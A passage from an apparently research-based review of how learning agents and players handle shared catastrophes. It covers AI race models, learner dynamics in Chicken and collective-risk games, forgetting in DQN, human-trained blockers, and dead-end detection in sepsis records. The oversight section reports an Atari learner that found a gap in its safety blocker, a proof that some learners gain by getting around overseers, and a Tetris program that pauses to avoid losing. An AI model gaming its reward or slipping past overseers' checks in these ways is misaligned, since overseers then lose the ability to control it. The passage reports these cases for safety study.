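With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 102 instead of 2. It rises to 1,002 if $D$ is 1,000, and to 910 if $D$ is 100 but the strike has only a 10% chance of success. In this case a worse disaster does deter a strike, because waiting avoids the disaster.

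Most real situations lie somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that if one player waits, the rival deploys with probability $\rho$, and otherwise nothing happens. Waiting is then worth $-\rho(1-\pi)D$, and the threshold becomes

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\rho)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

The disaster cancels completely only when $\rho = 1$. If the rival has a 10% chance of holding back, the threshold is 12 for $D = 100$ and 1,002 for $D = 10{,}000$. A large enough disaster can therefore be a strong deterrent even when the rival is unlikely to hold back.

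Fear can also make a nuclear first strike more likely. Schelling devotes a chapter to the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike because it expects the other to. Waiting then also risks war, so part of the harm from war counts equally against striking and waiting. If a side believes that striking first gives it a better chance of survival than waiting, a larger $D$ makes it more willing to strike.

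### The race to advanced AI

Tan mainly applies the model to the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In the model, the winner dominates the loser, and an AGI whose goals conflict with human values would ruin both. Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not by itself stop the race. It might raise the players' estimates of $D$, but $D$ does not affect their choice.

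A warning might even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. If a player puts its own chance of success at 50% and the rival's at 40%, acting first seems to reduce the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. This adds 10 to the value of acting if the loss from disaster is $D = 100$, and 100 if $D = 1{,}000$. Both players may reason this way, although they cannot both be right.

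Tan suggests changing the payoffs by making the players share the prize or by making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of the prize for players to wait until deployment benefits both of them overall. A liability of $2D$ would also make them wait, because the disaster costs each of the two players $D$. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up that much money for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller liability would still help.

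Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no country is certain to race, and that each is less likely to race if the other holds back. In the formula above, this would put $\rho$ below 1 and make it depend partly on what the first player does. They also doubt that the winner would dominate. Dominance might require a large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres.

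Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their view with payoffs of 3 each if neither country races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since it gains nothing against a rival that holds back. But racing still earns 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so holding back is weakly dominated. A learner that occasionally met a racing rival would gradually learn to race. They say that readers shouldn't rely much on their exact numbers, and a small change would alter this result. If racing alone gave 2.9 instead of 3, holding back would be better whenever the rival was at least about 91% likely to hold back too. They therefore recommend agreements with verification, to make it easier to trust a rival's restraint, and with penalties, to make racing less rewarding.

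## Simulated learners in games with a shared disaster

When two learning programs play Chicken, one may learn to dare while the other yields, both may learn to yield, or they may keep crashing. In simulations, a more severe crash doesn't reliably lead to a safer outcome. The result depends largely on how each program defines success and what it predicts the other will do.

### Learners with a standard of success

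In 2002, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated pairs of learners that know nothing about the game except the payoffs they receive. Their learning rule, adapted from a 1955 model by Bush and Mosteller, relies on an *aspiration level* $A$, the payoff above which an outcome counts as a success. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model and extended the analysis. After each round, the learner turns its payoff $\pi$ into a *stimulus* between −1 and 1:

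$$s = \frac{\pi - A}{\text{largest possible } |\pi - A|}.$$

It then changes the probability $p$ of the action it has just taken, at a learning rate $l$ between 0 and 1:

$$p \leftarrow \begin{cases} p + l\,s\,(1-p) & \text{if } s \geq 0,\\ p + l\,s\,p & \text{if } s < 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a player gets 4 for daring alone, 3 if both yield, 1 for yielding alone and 0 if both dare and crash. With an aspiration level of $A = 2$ and a learning rate of $l = 0.5$, a crash gives a stimulus of −1 and cuts a learner's probability of daring from 50% to 25%. If both yield, the stimulus is +0.5 and the probability of yielding rises from 50% to 62.5%.

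These learners would learn no more from a worse crash. If the crash's payoff were −1,000, its stimulus would still be −1, but the stimulus from mutual yielding would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.001, because the formula divides by the largest possible gap. A huge penalty has a similar effect on group-relative advantages.

If an outcome gives both players more than they aspire to, each repetition makes another more likely, and the pair can lock into it. The paper calculates figures mainly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its general results hold for any game with two players and two actions, including Chicken with the payoffs above.

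| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Where the pair can end up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | All four | Any of the four, including mutual daring |
| 0.5 | All except mutual daring | Mutual yielding, or one dares and the other yields |
| 2 | Mutual yielding | Mutual yielding, with probability 1 |
| 3.5 | None | No lasting outcome, so crashes keep recurring |

Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium of Chicken, but learners that aspire to a payoff of 2 stay there because they are satisfied with 3 and never compare it with the 4 they could get by not yielding. Learners that aspire to 3.5 are never both satisfied, and they keep crashing.

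Players can lock into mutual ruin only if their aspirations are below the payoff from a crash, so that a crash counts as a success. Aspirations can also adapt to experience. If they drift towards recent payoffs, a long series of crashes lowers them until another crash is hardly a disappointment. Macy and Flache found that adaptive aspirations made cooperation less stable and defection more stable.

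Unusual preferences can also make mutual disaster a stable outcome. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation in artificial systems* simulates 100 pairs of learning agents, each with a payoff that it finds most attractive. They play a version of Chicken that pays 4 for daring alone, 3 for mutual yielding, 2 for yielding alone and 1 if both dare and crash. Agents whose favourite payoff is above 3.5 treat the game as ordinary Chicken, and one ends up exploiting the other. Those with a favourite between 1.5 and 3.5 always prefer to yield. Below 1.5, mutual daring becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual yielding, because the 1 from a crash is closer to the favourite than the 2 from yielding alone. These agents can crash because their scoring favours it, like the learner that died early to avoid a penalty for each step. Whether a pair ends up crashing or yielding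 depends on how likely the two agents are to yield at the start.

### Fast learning, slow learning and mistakes

With an aspiration of 2, a pair is certain to yield eventually, but this may take a very long time. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four numbers as payoffs. Almost every pair was nearly certain to cooperate after 512 rounds at a learning rate of 0.5, but at a rate of 1/16 the learners were cooperating only about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds.

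The difference arises because a pair needs an unbroken series of mutual cooperation to lock in. Fast learners need only a few such rounds to become nearly certain of cooperating, while slow learners need so many that a failure almost always interrupts them. Fast learners that each start with a 90% probability of cooperating have about a 44% chance of cooperating in every round from then on. The figure is the same for Chicken, where mutual yielding gives the same stimulus. If both learners start at 50%, the chance is about 0.8% for a learning rate of 0.5 and less than 1 in $10^{16}$ for a learning rate of 1/16.

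Until then, slow learners tend to hover around a *self-correcting equilibrium*, a point where the expected changes cancel out and small deviations tend to shrink. In the Chicken example, both players yield half the time at this point, so they crash in about a quarter of their rounds. A low learning rate prolongs this dangerous phase here.

Izquierdo and colleagues also studied players that occasionally take the wrong action. Even rare mistakes prevent a pair from settling permanently on mutual yielding. Suppose two fast learners are almost certain to yield in Chicken and one dares by accident. It earns 4, and its probability of daring jumps from about 0 to 50%. The other earns only 1, less than it aspires to, and its probability of daring rises to 25%. The chance of a crash in the next round is therefore about 12.5%. If each player makes a mistake once in a thousand rounds, one of them dares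 by accident about once every 500 rounds. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs with a learning rate of 0.5 soon returned to cooperation after a mistake, but pairs with a learning rate of 0.25 usually took many rounds.

Mistakes can help a pair that has locked into always crashing. With an aspiration of −1, two fast learners in this position are satisfied with their payoff of 0, so they never stop on their own. But if one yields by accident, it gets 1, and its probability of yielding rises from 0 to 20%.

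### Learners that anticipate each other

The learners in Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, have much more information, since they know the payoffs and can predict each other's moves. In the paper's version of Chicken, each player gets 30 if both yield and −30 if both dare and crash. If only one dares, that player gets 40 and the other gets 0. Each learner follows the gradient of its expected payoff. Hutter ran 100 experiments of 1,000 steps for each setting.

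The simplest learners, which Hutter calls naive, treat the opponent as if it weren't learning. In each pair, one learned always to dare and the other always to yield, and small differences in their starting parameters decided which did which. They averaged 20 each instead of the 30 they would have had from mutual yielding, but they stopped crashing. If the opponent dares with probability $q$, raising one's own probability of daring changes the expected payoff at the rate

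$$10(1-q) - 30q = 10 - 40q.$$

This is positive when $q$ is below 1/4 and negative above it, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable here too.

A learner that expects its opponent to adjust can dare more often in situations where a naive learner would back off. If both players dare 90% of the time, the rate for naive learners is $10 - 36 = -26$, so both dare less often. But if each expects the other to drop to 10%, the rate becomes $10 - 4 = +6$, and both dare more often.

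Hutter found this outcome with two existing methods, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), which predict how the opponent will change its policy and try to influence that change. When they used a simplified forecast and looked far ahead, both players ended up daring and got −30 each, even though SOS was designed to prevent such "arrogant behavior". This didn't happen when the methods calculated the opponent's next step exactly, so the mutual daring came from a bad forecast. With the exact calculation, mutual yielding became the most likely of the four outcomes for LOLA pairs that looked certain moderate distances ahead, while in SOS pairs one player still dared and the other yielded. The better forecasts didn't clearly raise average payoffs above those of naive pairs.

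Looking ahead can also help one player exploit the other. In one pairing, an SOS learner that looked three times as far ahead as its opponent learned to dare almost regardless of what the opponent did, and the opponent got an average payoff of 0. But looking further ahead isn't always better. When one LOLA learner looked ten times as far ahead as another, it got 0 and its opponent averaged almost 40. Someone entering a program in this game to win would do best with a moderate look-ahead. If both sides do this, they average about 20 each, the same as naive learners.

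These programs calculate their adjustments from the payoff table, which already contains the −30 for a crash, so they don't have to crash to learn the penalty. They sometimes fail to avoid disaster anyway, which shows that having this information isn't enough. Their successes don't establish that a learner could discover the penalty safely.

### When both players expect the other to yield

One might expect people to play Chicken more carefully than programs do, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. *Prospect theory*, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, models this mathematically by measuring outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and, with typical parameter values, weighting losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, used it to simulate people playing against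 each other and against ordinary Q-learners. In their version of Chicken, both players get 0 if they yield, a player who dares alone gains 1 while the other loses 1, and each player loses 10 in a crash.

The study simulated "learning humans", who learned from experience, and "aware humans", who knew the payoffs from the start and followed a fixed rule. When two aware humans played each other, both dared in every round and lost 10 each time.

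This happens because an aware human assumes that the other player will give the best reply to whatever it does. It expects to gain 1 by daring, since the other's best reply is to yield, and to lose 1 by yielding, since the other's best reply is to dare. It therefore dares, without considering the loss of 10 from a crash. The assumption would make sense for a player that moves first in full view of the other, but here both move at once. Prospect theory explains little of the failure, since any player that preferred a gain of 1 to a loss of 1 would dare under this rule. Aware humans also don't learn, so they keep making the mistake after they crash.

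The same stubbornness was an advantage against learners, which adapted by yielding. Testing aware humans only against learners would have made the humans look successful and missed the disaster that happens when two aware humans play each other.

In games without memory, most pairs that included a learner settled on one player daring and the other yielding. When the learners could remember the last two rounds, some pairs yielded about 80% of the time and others about 60%. Players choosing independently at those rates would crash in 4% or 16% of rounds and lose an average of 0.4 or 1.6 per round. But with two of the three ways of setting the reference point, learners' average rewards approached 0 when they played each other, which suggests that they used their memory to coordinate and crashed less often than independent players would.

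The learners reached these results over 50,000 rounds, and a crash never ended the game. The Q-learners began by choosing at random in 30% of rounds, and this share fell gradually. Even if two of them had known from the start which should dare and which should yield, random choices alone would have made them crash in about 13% of the early rounds, and about 2,500 times in the whole run. If the first crash had ended the game, the pair would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the first hundred rounds.

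### Groups that share a risk

In a *collective-risk dilemma*, members of a group can contribute to a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone suffers a disaster with some probability. One player's contribution may achieve nothing, unlike in Chicken, where one player can avoid disaster by yielding. Researchers have studied collective-risk dilemmas with people, simple learners and language models.

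For example, six players have 40 each and can each contribute 20 to a shared fund. If the fund falls short of 120, there is a probability $r$ that all six lose whatever they have left. When the other five contribute, a player that also contributes keeps 20 for certain, while one that doesn't can expect $40(1-r)$. Contributing is therefore better if $r$ is above 1/2. But if even one other player refuses, the fund misses its target and every contribution is wasted.

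This makes the start of learning critical. If $r = 0.9$ and each of the other five players contributes with probability $c$, contributing is worth $20\,[c^5 + 0.1(1-c^5)]$ and refusing is worth 4, so contributing is better only if $c$ is above about 64%. Below that level, learners do better by refusing, and each one that stops contributing makes the target harder to reach. Raising the risk to 99% lowers the threshold to about 40%, so even near-certain disaster doesn't guarantee that learners will start to cooperate.

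In many real cases, the disaster comes after a delay and lasts a long time. A two-player example shows how this changes the game. While times are good, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player that defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each defector adds $q$ to the probability that the good times end after that round, and from then on both players lose $m$ in every round. If each player sticks to one action, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when

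$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,q\,(m+3) > 1,$$

and cooperating is better even against a defector when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,q\,(m-1) > 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ represents how much the players care about the future. When $q = 0.1$ and $m = 2$, $\gamma$ determines which kind of game they face.

| Discount factor | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects |
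|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| 0.8 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0.95 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Delay makes cooperation harder. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 usually makes collapse take much longer, and it raises the value of $\gamma$ above which cooperation is always the better choice from about 0.91 to 0.99. Severity also matters, because the second condition can never hold if $m$ is 1 or less, however much the players care about the future.

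Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) analysed a more general model, with any number of players and a chance of recovery, in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy for long-term collective action under risk of collapse*. They found the same three kinds of game. When collapse is severe enough but distant, greater concern for the future can turn a "tragedy", in which defection is always better, first into a coordination problem and then into a "comedy", in which cooperation is always better. Under some conditions, even strong concern for the future isn't enough.

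A learning program's designer sets its discount factor, which determines how much it values future rewards, so too little concern for the future is one of the few causes of disaster that a designer can change directly. However, a high discount factor only makes cooperation worthwhile for a player that knows about the collapse. A learner that doesn't know will see defection yield 4 instead of 3 round after round. With $q = 0.01$, a lone defector goes 100 rounds on average before the collapse, which in the two-player example is permanent. These games also have only two actions and very few situations to distinguish, so learners barely face the problem of tracing a collapse back to the action that caused it.

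Players may also face different risks. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, simulated populations of independent reinforcement learners in a collective-risk dilemma. They found that unequal wealth and unequal risk can each reduce cooperation and increase the group's losses. For example, suppose that in the six-player game a missed target would ruin three players with probability 90% and the other three with probability 40%. The average risk, 65%, would be high enough for everyone to contribute if all six faced it. But a player with a 40% risk can expect 24 from refusing and only 20 from contributing, even if all the others contribute. The low-risk players therefore learn to refuse, the fund misses its target, and the other three face a 90% chance of ruin that they cannot reduce.

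## Single learners facing catastrophe in simulators and hospital records

A learner without other players faces an easier problem, but it can still keep causing a disaster long after learning to avoid it. Researchers have worked out why this happens, and have also tried to prevent the learner from experiencing the disaster at all by using human overseers or records of disasters that happened to others.

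### How a learner forgets a danger

The table learner from the worked example never forgets, because an entry changes only when the learner tries that strategy again. DQN estimates all values with one neural network, so training on one situation can change its estimates for others.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why DQN forgets disasters it has learned to avoid. DQN stores its experiences in a buffer and trains on samples from it. Once it avoids a disaster, it collects only safe experiences, which gradually replace the disasters in the buffer. A buffer that holds the last 10,000 steps contains no disasters after 10,000 safe steps. Nothing then keeps the estimated value of the dangerous action low. A buffer that keeps everything only slows the process, since ten disasters in a million steps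 make up one sample in 100,000. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because it is stored with the disaster and leaves the buffer with it.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more per step the higher she stands, but dies if she goes over the edge at the top. DQN soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it ended up always walking uphill. It also kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart.

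Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that disaster will follow state $s$ within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each disaster, the states just before it go into a permanent danger buffer, and the earlier states of that run go into a safe one. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so dangerous states make up half its examples however rare disasters have become. DQN then moves its value estimates towards

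$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so a 10% chance of imminent disaster cost the learner 4, and the highest reward for a step was 1.

| Environment | Effect of adding fear to DQN |
|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | No more deaths after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Far better than DQN alone |
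| Asteroids | Fewer deaths and higher reward |
| Seaquest | About as many deaths, but higher reward |
| Freeway | Rapid learning, where DQN alone earned nothing |

In Cart-Pole, success depended on the fear radius. With a radius of five steps, some learners kept failing because the fear model detected the danger too late to keep the pole from falling. A radius of 20 steps left time to correct the mistake. Replaying past catastrophes to DQN more often, without a fear model, did not improve its results.

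Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner in Seaquest may have accepted deaths in exchange for points, since the fear penalty is finite and enough points can outweigh it. They also prove that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time near danger. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this bound is 0.005 for the $\lambda$ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but 0.4 for a $\lambda$ of 40. The method therefore suits tasks that can be done well while staying far from danger. A robot barber would be a harder case, because the closest safe shave comes very near to injuring the customer.

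In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues found the same forgetting in the video game Pong, where they made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. A program blocked the learner from entering the zone and penalised each attempt. Even after mastering the game, the learner tried to enter about once every 80 episodes. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to about once every 330 episodes, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the learner's choices. Removing the randomness alone didn't help. While training continued, the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

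Freezing a policy once it is safe would prevent this, but a frozen learner cannot adapt to anything new. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares learners whose tasks change over time and still finds this conflict. Methods designed for safety violated fewer safety limits than ordinary ones but forgot more, while methods designed to preserve old skills often compromised safety. In one comparison, a method that combined both aims had the fewest violations and little forgetting, but it earned a lower reward.

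*SafeAdapt* (2026) guarantees that a learner does not forget how to stay safe on an old task when it trains on a new one. It computes a range of network parameters that keep behaviour on the old task safe, then restricts training to that range. The guarantee depends on covering every safety-critical state, so it applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions. Restricting the parameters may also make the new task harder to learn in larger environments.

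### Human overseers

A fear model needs examples of catastrophe before it can predict one, but Saunders and colleagues wanted a learner that made no catastrophic mistake even at the start of training. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched the learner play an Atari game in slow motion. Whenever it chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The team then trained an image-recognition network, called a *blocker*, to imitate the researcher's decisions, and the blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

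Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome per game to count as a catastrophe. Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 of these outcomes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

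Learners that received penalties without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, although in Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded anything they could gain.

These catastrophes were relatively easy to prevent because the learner could avoid each of them at the last moment. The overseer only had to recognise the danger and needed no skill at the game. But in Pong, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so an overseer who steps in just before the loss often cannot prevent it.

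Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled player earns more than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the pursuing Coyote to kill it. The blocker apparently did not detect the danger because this position looked so different from its training examples. Deaths became almost as frequent as they were without oversight.

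Random exploration led the learner to a gap in the blocker, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour, so the learner could get past the blocker without knowing anything about it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. At that rate, a learner would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

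Human time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t\,\rho\,N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or nearly four and a half hours. But once the learner mostly avoids the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days to collect. A learner that is fairly safe from the start is therefore much more expensive to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose ledges are spread over many rooms, a person might have to watch for at least a year.

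Whether a learner adapts to an overseer that modifies its actions depends partly on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning ignores these modifications in the long run, while methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to get around them.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train robots with human help generally still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* instead has a second learning agent decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, though a human can still take over if needed.

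### Showing the learner what to fear

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach a learner to fear death from examples, much as a parent's warning can teach a child to fear a busy road. In their simulated environment, death ends the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no signal that dying was bad. They gave a network 38 short sequences that approached death and 38 that did not. During training, the network compared the learner's last three views with these examples, and the learner received a negative reward if the resemblance to the deadly ones exceeded a threshold.

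| Method | Average steps per episode (maximum 150) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 |
| Earlier version based on single images | 61 |

The learner survived longer with fear than without it at the low and middle thresholds. At the high threshold, fear applied only to near copies of the examples, and the learner died sooner than without it. The earlier version gave a small negative reward at every step, so dying early was the best choice, as with the step penalties described above.

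Sanchez and colleagues' agent earned an average reward of at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that had an optimal policy to learn from, so their claim that it can solve such environments is overstated. The agent also still died despite the examples. At the middle threshold it almost never reached the goal, so its average of 135 steps means that at least about one episode in ten ended in death.

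### Unfamiliar environments

Designers often let the learner fail catastrophically in a simulator, where the failures do no harm. This helps only if the avoidance it learns there carries over to situations the simulator didn't contain.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested learners on 5×5 maps, each with one goal and one square of lava. A learner earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava and 0 if it ran out of time. The researchers trained it on some maps until its performance stopped improving, then tested it on new ones without further learning. Even after training on 1,000 maps, DQN still walked into lava on some new maps, although the lava looked and worked the same and only the layout had changed.

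Two changes considerably reduced these failures: averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake counted for less, and adding a blocker trained on the learner's own catastrophes. With more than 100 training maps, the learner also solved fewer maps when it had the blocker, probably because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves.

Averaging hardly helped in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect the delay between mistake and disaster is responsible. On the small maps, disaster follows one step after the wrong move, whereas a bad jump in CoinRun ends in the lava several steps later, and the player cannot change course in mid-air. The scoring may also have contributed, because running out of time carried the same 5-point penalty as falling into the lava. Apart from discounting,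 the learner therefore had no reason to prefer the harmless failure.

Disagreement among the networks helped to predict falls into the lava, so Kenton and colleagues propose that the learner call a human when it expects to fall. The predictions were much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead, but one step before the lava the player is usually already in the air, and a human could do no more than the learner.

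Later work tries to make learners careful in new environments. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a predictive model in varied simulators, which the learner then used to avoid likely catastrophes in an unfamiliar environment. This learner failed less often and collected more reward than learners that adapted in other ways.

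The gap that Kenton and colleagues found still affects methods designed for safety. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight such methods on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that kept within the safety limits during training frequently broke them with new patients. Adding a *shield*, which predicts the effect of each action and filters out unsafe ones, increased the time that blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13–14%, even for strong methods.

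A shield depends on accurate predictions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), which studies changes in properties such as friction and mass, warns of false confidence when the training data contain few extreme cases. Catastrophe is also most likely in those cases. *Guardian* (2025) reports that a safety guard trained on existing data coped better with unfamiliar safety limits than several alternatives. One of its measures is the time until the first violation, so a better score can mean only that the failure came later. In tests on unseen maps, *SAFTER* (2026) reached the goal more often with a filter that checks whether the learner can still recover, but it generally took longer than methods that check only the current state.

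### Learning from patients who died

Doctors cannot let a program experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of many who died. Fatemi and colleagues used such records to look for dead-ends, the states from which a bad outcome is certain. For each treatment, their method estimates the lowest achievable probability of death and the highest achievable probability of recovery. The first, with a negative sign, is the dead-end value described earlier. The second comes from a reward of +1 for recovery.

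They first checked both estimates in Life-Gate, a small test world that contains both dead-ends and gates that lead to survival. In the dead-end region, the first estimate should be −1 and the second 0, so each can be used to check the other. The most useful warnings come just outside the region, where the agent can still turn back.

The hospital data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each record contained 44 measurements, which the researchers combined into four-hour steps. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised the patient's history as a state, a second estimated the risk of death and a third the chance of recovery. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 examples included two from a separate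 store of final steps before death. The danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues serves the same purpose.

The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for 20%. They set the red-flag thresholds at −0.25 for the first estimate and 0.75 for the second, and the yellow-flag thresholds at −0.15 and 0.85. In theory a dead-end has a value of −1, so a red flag can appear when the risk is much lower than certain death. They judged a patient's state by the median estimate across the 25 treatments instead of the best estimate, to limit the effect of extreme errors. A patient with a poor median might still have had a good option.

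A day before death, the networks marked more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died as harmful to their chances of survival, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also identified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one, so even a low false positive rate can produce a large share of false alarms. The dead-end rates correspond to about eight of the 282 test patients who died and about five of the 2,660 who survived.

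Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The estimates turned downwards 4 to 8 hours (one or two time steps) before the flag, which the researchers describe as notice of a deterioration before doctors visibly responded. Some decline before a flag is inevitable, because a flag appears only when an estimate crosses its threshold. The similar divergence in ordinary clinical measures around that time is more persuasive. But the flag comes after the downturn, so doctors would get the extra hours only from stricter thresholds, which would also cause more false alarms.

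### What the records cannot show

The 12% is the networks' estimate. Nobody observed what would have happened to these patients under another treatment, and the doctors' choices can make a good treatment look dangerous.

Suppose a strong dose lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% for mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severely ill patients and 10 of 100 mildly ill ones. About 36 of the 100 patients on the strong dose die, compared with 9 or 10 of the 100 others. The dose helps both groups, yet it looks almost four times as deadly as going without it. A network can correct for this if its inputs show how ill each patient is, and 44 measurements contain much of that information. But doctors also respond to things that aren't among the measurements.

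Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before the turning point, both in the networks' estimates and on a standard score of organ failure. They conclude that the two groups were not inherently different. The comparison makes large differences in recorded health unlikely, but it cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

A dead-end is even harder to establish than a harmful treatment, because it means that no sequence of treatments could have saved the patient. With 25 options at each of 18 steps over 72 hours, there are about $10^{25}$ possible sequences, but the records contain fewer than 20,000 patients. The networks have to estimate the outcomes of the other sequences by generalising. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks probably extrapolate beyond the data, and the same doubt applies to their finding that better treatments were available.

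The researchers also treated the last entry for a patient who did not survive as death, even when staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked for treatment to end. A network trained on these cases may partly learn when doctors give up. Some patients' notes mention a move to comfort care, which Fatemi and colleagues take as confirmation that dead-ends exist. The move shows that the doctors had lost hope, but it doesn't prove that nothing could have helped.

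Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at a second hospital or ask doctors to review its warnings. They say the method should assist doctors and never be the sole reason to withhold treatment.

### Taking over before it is too late

In a simulator, researchers can test whether an alternative action would have prevented the disaster. Zhang and colleagues use dead-ends to decide when a learner needs rescuing. Their system has a *task policy*, which chooses actions to earn reward, and a *recovery policy*, which chooses actions only for safety. A safety critic estimates the danger of each action the task policy proposes, and if the danger is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. Zhang and colleagues also mention a later version of the hospital method that detects dead-ends earlier by taking risk into account.

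An earlier method, Recovery RL, worked similarly but measured danger by what would happen if the task policy stayed in control. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and concludes that all narrow roads are too dangerous. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could practise on them. Their critic therefore estimates whether the recovery policy could still prevent an accident.

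They prove that this keeps the learner out of dead-ends if nothing happens by chance and every dead-end leads to failure within $H$ steps. The critic discounts future failures, so a dead-end has a value of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, while a state from which the best recovery policy can escape has a value of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, every dead-end has a value of at least 0.387, so a threshold of 0.35 separates the two kinds of state. When outcomes depend on chance, even the best recovery policy may sometimes fail, so safe states can have values above 0 and a threshold may no longer separate them from dead-ends.

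The proof also assumes that the recovery policy and the critic are already as good as possible. In practice, both learn beforehand from recorded data that include unsafe runs, so another learner or driver has already had the accidents. Zhang and colleagues report that their method achieved higher reward and fewer safety violations than competing methods in simulated control tasks, but did not eliminate violations.

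## Experiments on reward design

Designers have to decide how much a disaster should count against everything an agent can gain. A poor choice can make the agent avoid the whole task or exploit the scoring. For example, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games and pauses Tetris just before losing. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but Murphy says the work is entirely real.

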